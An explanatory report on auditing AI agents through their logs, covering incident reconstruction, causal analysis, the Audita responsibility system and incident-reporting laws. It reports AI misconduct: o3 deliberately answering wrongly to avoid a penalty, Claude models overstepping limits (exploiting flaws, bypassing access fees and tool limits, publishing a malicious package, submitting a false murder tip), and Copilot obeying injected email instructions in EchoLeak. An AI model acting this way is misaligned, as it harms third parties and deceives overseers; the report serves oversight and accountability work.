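The average score was 20.8% over all 50 tasks and 40.0% over the sound half, so it must have been about 1.6% over the faulty half. Half of the test was nearly impossible to pass, and even a perfect agent would have scored little more than 50%. The corrected figure of 40.0% may be somewhat too high, because a search that starts from failures is less likely to find faults that let agents pass wrongly. But another team had already found many of the same problems, so Kirgis and colleagues probably didn't just discard hard tasks.

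The logs also showed a difference between two agents with roughly equal scores, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo. In the 13 sound tasks where the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the policy, GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper credit, refund or upgrade. Both models are old, but a similar difference could matter to any company that chooses between agents by their scores.

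The bank's test could have the same flaw as the airline test. If its answer key still used the 40% lending limit after the bank raised it to 45%, an agent that correctly applied the new limit would fail, and an auditor who saw only the pass rate would blame the agent.

For such audits, Kirgis and colleagues recommend that auditors decide beforehand what they want to learn from the logs, because that determines which errors matter. An auditor looking for a rare disaster, such as an agent deleting a database, can accept a few false alarms because people can check them by hand, but missing the one real case would be much worse. An auditor who wants to estimate how often something happens has to limit both false alarms and missed cases, and test the automatic labels against human ones on logs that nobody used to write the labeling instructions.

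### Confidentiality and cost

Companies have good reasons to keep logs from outsiders. Logs can reveal trade secrets and private data, and if test logs are published, later models can learn the answers in training. Kirgis and colleagues propose anonymising the logs and giving access only to independent evaluators. This addresses most of the concern, although the public then has to trust the evaluators. The bank should replace personal details with consistent codes rather than delete them, so that the auditor can still compare documents.

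Cost is a more practical obstacle. An agent's log can run to a million tokens, and a strong model may have to read it several times while the auditor refines the instructions. A fixed budget might be better spent on more tests. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a judge reads a log only a few times, whereas the agent had to process its growing context at every step. They also argue that auditors learn more from reading a few logs closely than from additional runs. They don't estimate the saving, but the airline case supports them, since more runs on the 25 faulty tasks would only have measured the wrong thing more precisely.

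Sampling limits the time the bank's audit takes. If an auditor takes two hours to trace one note, a sample of 59 takes 118 hours, compared with the 833 hours the bank's own reviewers spend checking every note.

Automatic judges can also be wrong, and checking each one with another judge could go on forever. Kirgis and colleagues argue that finding a particular behaviour in a finished log is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. That is plausible, but judges of citations disagree widely even on short texts, so an auditor still needs a set of human labels to check them against.

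### Records kept for show

An organisation can pass an audit of its paperwork without becoming any easier to hold to account. In *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026) warn that voluntary measures such as audits and certification can become "performative" or fall under the influence of dominant companies when there are no credible evaluation methods or companies share too little information. The AI Act doesn't remove this risk, because a system can meet Article 12's logging requirements even if nobody reads the logs.

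The best protection is to test whether the records work. An auditor can have an outsider reconstruct a run from its log, and can ask how many planted errors the bank's reviewers caught. If reviewers sign off on every note but miss most of the planted errors, their signatures are weak evidence that they checked the notes, even if the file looks complete. AS 1215 applies the same principle to auditors, whose files must show that they did the work, not merely that they completed a form.

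### Testing the system from outside

Some audits don't need the company's records. An auditor could run the postcode test from outside, with invented applications. This may be the best method for questions about average behaviour, such as discrimination, because it doesn't rely on logs that the bank could falsify. More generally, some people argue that results are what matter, and that auditors should not dictate how an agent reaches them.

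External tests can't show what happened to a particular applicant, or whether a person approved a file search. Kirgis and colleagues add that a test is supposed to predict behaviour in real use. An agent that reaches a good result through a dangerous shortcut may not reach it again when conditions change slightly, and only the log shows the shortcut.

A system may also behave differently under test. AS 1105 has a similar warning about people, who may do a task differently when an auditor is watching. Kirgis and colleagues cite a log in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions wrongly because performing too well would lead to a penalty. The score from such a run would understate the model's ability, and an auditor who saw only the answers could not tell why.

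### Auditing companies that only use a model

The bank reaches its model through an API and can't see inside it. The developer can revise the model without a published schedule, and its customers may not understand the consequences. Percy and d'Avila Garcez argue that when the biggest risks come from the underlying models, auditing companies like the bank should matter less than licensing suppliers, certifying models, setting up independent safety bodies and reporting incidents.

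In one hypothetical example, a government agency uses an AI system to look for security threats in public messages. The system combines the work of a model developer, a platform, an integrator and the agency itself. Staff gradually use it to monitor the whole population, and some learn to get around its safeguards. Internal auditors can't see enough of the model or of what users do, and outside auditors have limited access, so the problems are discovered late.

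This is a fair point about faults in the model, since the bank's auditor can't find out why a new version started to misread credit reports. But most of the failures in the mortgage example came from the bank, which used an old policy index, postponed the rebuild, and had a privacy filter that could remove a date of birth. Certifying the model would have caught none of these. Percy and d'Avila Garcez also leave room for independent auditors to check claims at several points in the supply chain, so they are arguing more about where to concentrate effort than for exempting the bank.

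EU law will give some companies better access to their suppliers. Under Article 25, the provider of a high-risk system and the company that supplies its model must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The Omnibus makes breaches punishable by fines. This duty also will not apply to credit systems until December 2027. If the bank built the agent, it is the provider and can demand such an agreement. If it bought the agent from a vendor, the vendor has that right, and the bank's auditor will get only the access that the bank negotiated in its contract.

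## Reconstructing an incident from the records

The bank finds out whether its contract gives it enough access when someone has to explain a wrong refusal. An incident review has six steps: preserve the records, establish the timeline, list the possible causes, test them, assign responsibility, and report. The order matters because a team may destroy evidence if it starts with repairs, or collect only the records that support its conclusion if it starts by assigning blame.

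### Preserving the records

If the mortgage agent used an out-of-date policy index, rebuilding the index may overwrite the only copy of what the agent searched. The bank should first stop automatic deletion and copy the index, prompts, scaffold and settings. Similarly, under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, which covers serious incidents, a provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

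Other people hold some of the evidence. The model provider may delete its copy of the text within 30 days, so the bank has to ask for it at once. The bank should also ask the credit bureau for its record of the request. Ezell and colleagues point out that users may also know which accounts and permissions an agent had, how the browser was set up and which software was on the computer. Developers could ask users for these details, as many software companies do when a program fails.

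### Fixing the timeline

A timeline should show when each party learned of an event as well as when it happened. A case from 2026 shows why. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of unintended action by Claude models:

- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
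- getting around a token or fee that restricted access to data
- using link-shortening services to escape the limits of a tool for fetching pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task, it works around a restriction instead of stopping.

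In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages. It reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide and filled in the tip form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reproduces the text, in which the model "recalled" seeing someone who matched the perpetrator's description near the street named on the page, although the page gave no such description.

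The date on which Anthropic found the tip comes from Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | The model submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic finds it in its test logs | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police, who then find the tip in the website's records | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

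The police called the delay of more than two months in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". They heard of it after 81 days, and 72 of those passed before anyone noticed the evidence, which was in the log the whole time. If Anthropic had kept its test logs for only 30 days, its default for API customers' text, the evidence would have been deleted in August.

Anthropic's log contained the model's instructions and the text it submitted, but it couldn't show whether a detective had acted on the tip. The police found from their own records that the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, Fortune reported. Those records also independently confirm that the tip was submitted.

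Outsiders can't check the other cases in this way. Anthropic judges that all the cases it has found so far had minimal real-world impact, but it doesn't name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

### Finding the right records

A reviewer can also miss an incident by searching too few records. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

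Anthropic had found the first three incidents by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access. The company noticed this in August, while assembling records for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The missed transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, that contained simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those in the second stage. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

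Anthropic published that result on 9 September and found the false murder tip 19 days later. The two findings are compatible because Anthropic considers the tip much less severe than the four break-ins. But a reader could easily take "no other cases of similar severity" to mean "no other cases". A review should therefore state which records it searched, which it left out, and what it was looking for.

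### Three kinds of cause

After establishing the timeline, the reviewer lists everything that could have led to the harm. Ezell and colleagues sort causes into three kinds, drawing on methods that aviation investigators use to trace an accident from an individual error back to an organisation's practices. The table lists invented causes of each kind for the mixed-up credit file.

| Kind of cause | Where to look | Possible cause |
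|---|---|---|
| System | Training data and feedback, learning methods, system prompt, scaffold | A privacy filter removed the date of birth from the request |
| Context | The task, the tools, the available information | The bureau's service returned the first file that matched the name |
| Cognitive error | Observation, understanding, decision-making, action | The agent overlooked a different date of birth on the report |

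System factors stay the same from one use to the next, so one can cause a class of incidents. If the filter cut the date from this request, it probably cut dates from other requests too. Contextual factors are specific to the task or environment.

Cognitive errors are flaws in what the agent did. An agent can fail to detect an input, misjudge what it means, choose a bad course of action, or carry out a good one badly. Ezell and colleagues use the term to describe behaviour and don't assume that agents think as people do.

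The cognitive error is the cause closest to the harm, but system and contextual factors lead to it. A review that ends with "the agent overlooked the date" therefore leaves the bank little to fix. Examining the system and contextual factors shows that the bank could change the filter or require the bureau to reject requests without a date of birth.

Sometimes no single factor explains an incident. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had combined to cause the problem. A reviewer who tested the changes one at a time might have cleared them all.

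### What the public could not learn about EchoLeak

EchoLeak is the flaw that let an attacker extract confidential data through Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an email. Ezell and colleagues used it to see how much of an incident someone can explain with the three kinds of cause and only public information.

| Kind of cause | What public information supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
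| System | The scaffold stopped neither the hidden instructions coming in nor the data going out | How the scaffold's defences worked and why they failed |
| Context | The attacker could put instructions into an inbox that Copilot could read | Which kinds of email would succeed |
| Cognitive error | The model followed the instructions | Whether it mistook them for the user's request, or distinguished them and complied anyway |

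The fix depends on why the model followed the instructions in the email, which is still unknown. Marking outside text more clearly might help if the model confused the email with the user's request. If it distinguished the two and complied anyway, clearer marking would do little, and Microsoft would need to change the model's training or block the data from leaving.

Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it, but outsiders can't tell which of these problems the fix addressed or how much risk remains. Investigators with access could mark the email as untrusted and rerun the same version of Copilot to test whether it had treated the email as trusted input.

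### Testing the causes

Each possible cause implies a prediction about what would happen without it. In the bank's case, the reviewer can switch off the privacy filter and replay the request against a test copy of the bureau's service. If the right file comes back, the filter was a cause.

Anthropic tested possible causes of its three July incidents by re-running the models from chosen points in the transcripts, changing the evidence given to them, and checking whether their actions changed. The results differed between models.

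Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the environment as a simulation. In July, Anthropic accepted this explanation and called the incidents closer to operational failures.

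If that explanation was right, better evidence that the internet was real should have stopped the model. In the re-runs, better evidence made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown each tool result without the earlier context, were also much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness, and regrets making strong claims based only on what the model had written about its beliefs.

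Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise, because the company was reachable and had the same name as the fictional target. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so the missing information about permission was a cause in this case.

An internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it recognised that the systems were real, but in most of the re-runs it continued. A reviewer with only the original transcript might have praised its caution. Reviewers need repeated runs to learn whether a model stops consistently.

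These tests found causes in the models' behaviour and in the information they received, but did not definitely trace those causes to training. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the test environments had been cut off from the internet, as intended. Disconnecting them is an effective fix even though the deeper cause is unknown.

Because Anthropic was investigating its own models, it has given METR access to transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information, to get an outside view. The first agreement lasts eight weeks and can be extended. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers give investigators of severe incidents secure access, either on site or through a special interface, to the same model version and software as in the incident.

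An investigator could also use a re-run to study the false murder tip. Anthropic's instructions banned the model from several kinds of action, including logging in, buying things and sending anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions", in the words quoted by Bot Mutiny. The investigator could add a ban on submitting forms and repeat the task many times. If the model stopped submitting tips, the gap in the instructions was a cause, and if it continued, the investigator would have to look for other causes. The test should use a saved copy of the page, because a live re-run could send the police another false tip.

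### Looking for one culprit

When several agents and people contribute to an outcome, knowing the causes doesn't settle who is responsible. Researchers have tried giving a language model the log of a failed run and asking it which agent made the decisive mistake and at which step. The Who&When benchmark tested this in 2025 on logs from teams of agents. The best methods named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

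Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, cite those figures as the earlier baseline. They repeated the test on the benchmark's 184 logs with the open model Qwen2.5-72B and three prompting methods. The best results were 51% for the agent and 34% for the step. A reviewer could not rely on that model's answers to settle a dispute, though current models are well ahead of it and may do better.

The benchmark's labels also identify only one culprit per log. In 58.7% of the logs, an agent whose role was to check or coordinate the work stayed silent during the decisive error, yet the label identifies a different agent as the culprit. For a wrong mortgage note, such a label would identify the note's author but omit the officer who should have checked it.

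### How Audita grades responsibility

Audita is a system for recording what agents, machines and people tell one another to do, and for working out afterwards how much each contributed to a harmful outcome. Every message has its author's signature, lists the earlier messages it acts on, and states the effect it should have. The messages go into a tamper-evident log that uses Merkle trees. The analysis then takes four steps:

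1. The operator defines the harmful outcome, such as "the bank refused an applicant who met its rules".
2. For each command that might have led to the outcome, the software checks whether the stated effect took place and contributed to it. It drops any command that fails this test.
3. Among the remaining commands, it looks for the smallest sets whose removal would have prevented the outcome. This is the counterfactual test.
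4. It grades each set, then re-runs the case without those commands to confirm the result.

The grade is

grade = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

X is the set of commands that the software removes. W is the set of other facts that the software has to keep as they were so that, for example, a backup doesn't cause the same harm. The vertical bars mean the number of items in a set. If removing one command is enough and nothing has to be held fixed, the grade is 1/(1 + 0) = 1.

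Suppose the bank uses two agents, and its decision system refuses a mortgage if either one sends the command "refuse". Both send it, the affordability agent because it added up the debts wrongly and the credit agent because it has the wrong person's file.

| Affordability agent's command | Credit agent's command | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | Sent | Refused |
| Sent | Removed | Refused |
| Removed | Sent | Refused |
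| Removed | Removed | Approved |

Removing either command alone does not prevent the refusal, so a method that removes one at a time would clear both agents. Audita finds that removing both commands prevents it, so X contains two commands, W is empty, and each agent gets 1/(2 + 0) = 1/2.

Now suppose the decision system rejected the credit agent's command because the agent's access had expired. That command had no effect and drops out in step 2. Removing the affordability agent's command is now enough to prevent the refusal, so that agent gets 1 and the credit agent gets 0. The two messages could look the same as before, so a reviewer who reads only the messages can't tell the two cases apart.

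The grades needn't add up to 1, because they are not shares of the blame. In the original case of the mixed-up file, suppose the bank's filter removed the date of birth, the bureau matched files by name alone, and the loan officer didn't compare the dates. If correcting any one of these would have prevented the refusal, each gets a grade of 1. The officer's failure to compare the dates counts because Audita treats a required action that nobody took as a possible cause.

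A high grade doesn't mean that someone was at fault. To judge fault, Du and Chen borrow four questions from negligence law: whether the party had a duty, whether it breached that duty, whether the breach made a difference, and what harm followed. If the bank's rules told the officer to compare the dates, the officer breached a duty. The bureau kept to its duties if its contract allowed searches by name alone, even though it helped to cause the refusal.

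The finding on fault therefore depends heavily on the standard of conduct. When Du and Chen changed only that standard and kept the facts the same, the finding changed in 69.8% of cases. A bank that writes down its officers' duties only after an incident can largely choose who is at fault. Du and Chen intend the result as evidence for insurers, regulators and courts, which still have to decide on legal liability.

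### Audita's results

Du and Chen tested Audita on a group of agents that solved school-level maths problems. A planner assigned the work, three solvers answered, an aggregator combined the answers, and a verifier checked the result. The researchers planted faults. They also built CulpaBench, a set of simulated robot accidents modelled on 42 public accident records. The table shows the total difference between each method's grades and the correct ones, so lower is better.

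| Method | Maths problems | CulpaBench average |
|---|---|---|
| Language model asked to name the culprit from the whole log | 0.589 | 0.303 |
| Removing one command at a time | 0.408 | 0.433 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 | 0.452 |
| Audita | 0.170 | 0.000 |

A version of Audita that was not given the correct answers to the maths problems did slightly better, at 0.159. This matters in practice because a bank reviewing a refusal has no answer key.

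In 138 of the 145 failed maths runs, a solver and the aggregator were jointly responsible, so a method that names only one culprit would miss the other. On 300 simulated accidents where nobody was to blame, Audita assigned no blame, while the language models named someone in every run, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer.

Audita's perfect score on CulpaBench shows that the software applies its definition of responsibility properly, but not that the definition is right, because the benchmark's correct grades come from the same definition. A court might divide responsibility differently. All the accidents were simulated. On the smallest of three models tested with the maths problems, the Shapley value did better than Audita (0.041 against 0.111).

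Audita also needs to re-run the case, which isn't possible with the Who&When logs. On those logs, a reduced version of Audita identified the right agent in 41% of cases and the right step in 32%, about the same as the language models.

Forged records led the software to blame an innocent party in all 450 attempts when it used an unsigned copy of the log, but had no effect on the result when it used the signed log. Deleted messages made the grades less certain, but the range Audita reported always included the right grade.

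An insider with a valid key can still manipulate events. In 600 simulated incidents, attackers made an innocent party a real cause of the harm. Audita gave that party a grade of 1 but never found it at fault, because it had broken none of its duties.

### What Audita assumes

Audita's guarantees depend on three assumptions.

Re-running the case exactly requires fixed model weights, repeatable serving software and a controlled environment. With a hosted closed model, such as the bank's, Audita has to repeat the run many times and report a probability instead.

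Reconstructing an incident from a log assumes that all influence between the parties passes through the recorded channel. If the head of lending operations phones an officer and says not to bother with the dates, the log won't show it, and the officer may take all the blame. Du and Chen measured this effect by moving 31% of the coordination in their simulations off the record, which made 0.157 of the responsibility invisible on their scale. Audita never assigned anyone too much responsibility in 1,200 simulations, but people in a real office have more ways to communicate. A reviewer should therefore also interview people and collect emails and phone records.

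**Nobody steals a signing key.** If someone does, the log will attribute the thief's messages to the key's owner.

Computing time is another limit, because it doubles with each additional command that might be a cause. Audita can handle about eight such commands in one second. With that doubling, 20 would take over an hour and 30 would take about seven weeks, so reviewers of a large incident would first have to narrow the list by hand.

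### Reporting the incident

The final report should let readers compare the incident with others. Ezell and colleagues describe two accidents involving the same type of autonomous vehicle and similar injuries. Unexpected braking triggered one, and a misidentified stop sign triggered the other. The two accidents would look the same in a database that records only "collision" and "injury".

Public incident databases rely on news stories and voluntary reports, which rarely include logs. Companies have the logs but little reason to publish what they find in them. Regulators can demand the evidence, although they may lack the expertise to analyse it.

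Several laws now require some reports, mostly about severe harm. The table gives the deadline for the first report and the rules on evidence.

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The system, unaltered until the authorities know; logs for at least six months under Article 19 |
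| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | Information gathered about the incident, for at least five years |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Unredacted versions of published safety documents, for five years; no specific rule on logs |
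| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | Amendments brought the Act close to California's law |

Article 73 of the AI Act covers only high-risk systems, so in practice it will not affect the bank's agent until the rules for credit systems apply in December 2027. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The harm can be indirect. The European Commission's draft guidelines of September 2025 include cases where a person acts on a wrong output, such as a doctor relying on a faulty analysis of a scan. One mistaken mortgage refusal would probably not count unless it broke a law such as the ban on discrimination.

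A provider may send an incomplete report first and add to it later. The provider must also investigate and take corrective action. If the bank, as a deployer, notices a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately.

The voluntary general-purpose AI code helps developers of the most capable models show that they meet the AI Act's duty to track and report serious incidents, which has applied since August 2025. It calls for the most detailed account of causes. Ezell and colleagues quote a draft that required the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable" and an analysis of the outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind them. The final code keeps both requirements. Developers must also send updates at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

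**The state laws.** California's law has applied since January 2026. It covers four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to escape control or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

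The report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. An investigator could not reconstruct a run from these details. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has a shorter deadline. The federal government may add its own reporting duty, since Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026) also reported a White House mandate for AI companies to report security incidents.

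The false murder tip probably fell below the threshold of all four rules in the table, because it caused no death, injury or comparable harm. Even for a more serious incident, the deadlines start on the day a company becomes aware of it or determines that it occurred. Anthropic told the police nine days after finding the tip, so it would have met a 15-day deadline even though the tip had gone unnoticed in its logs for 72 days.
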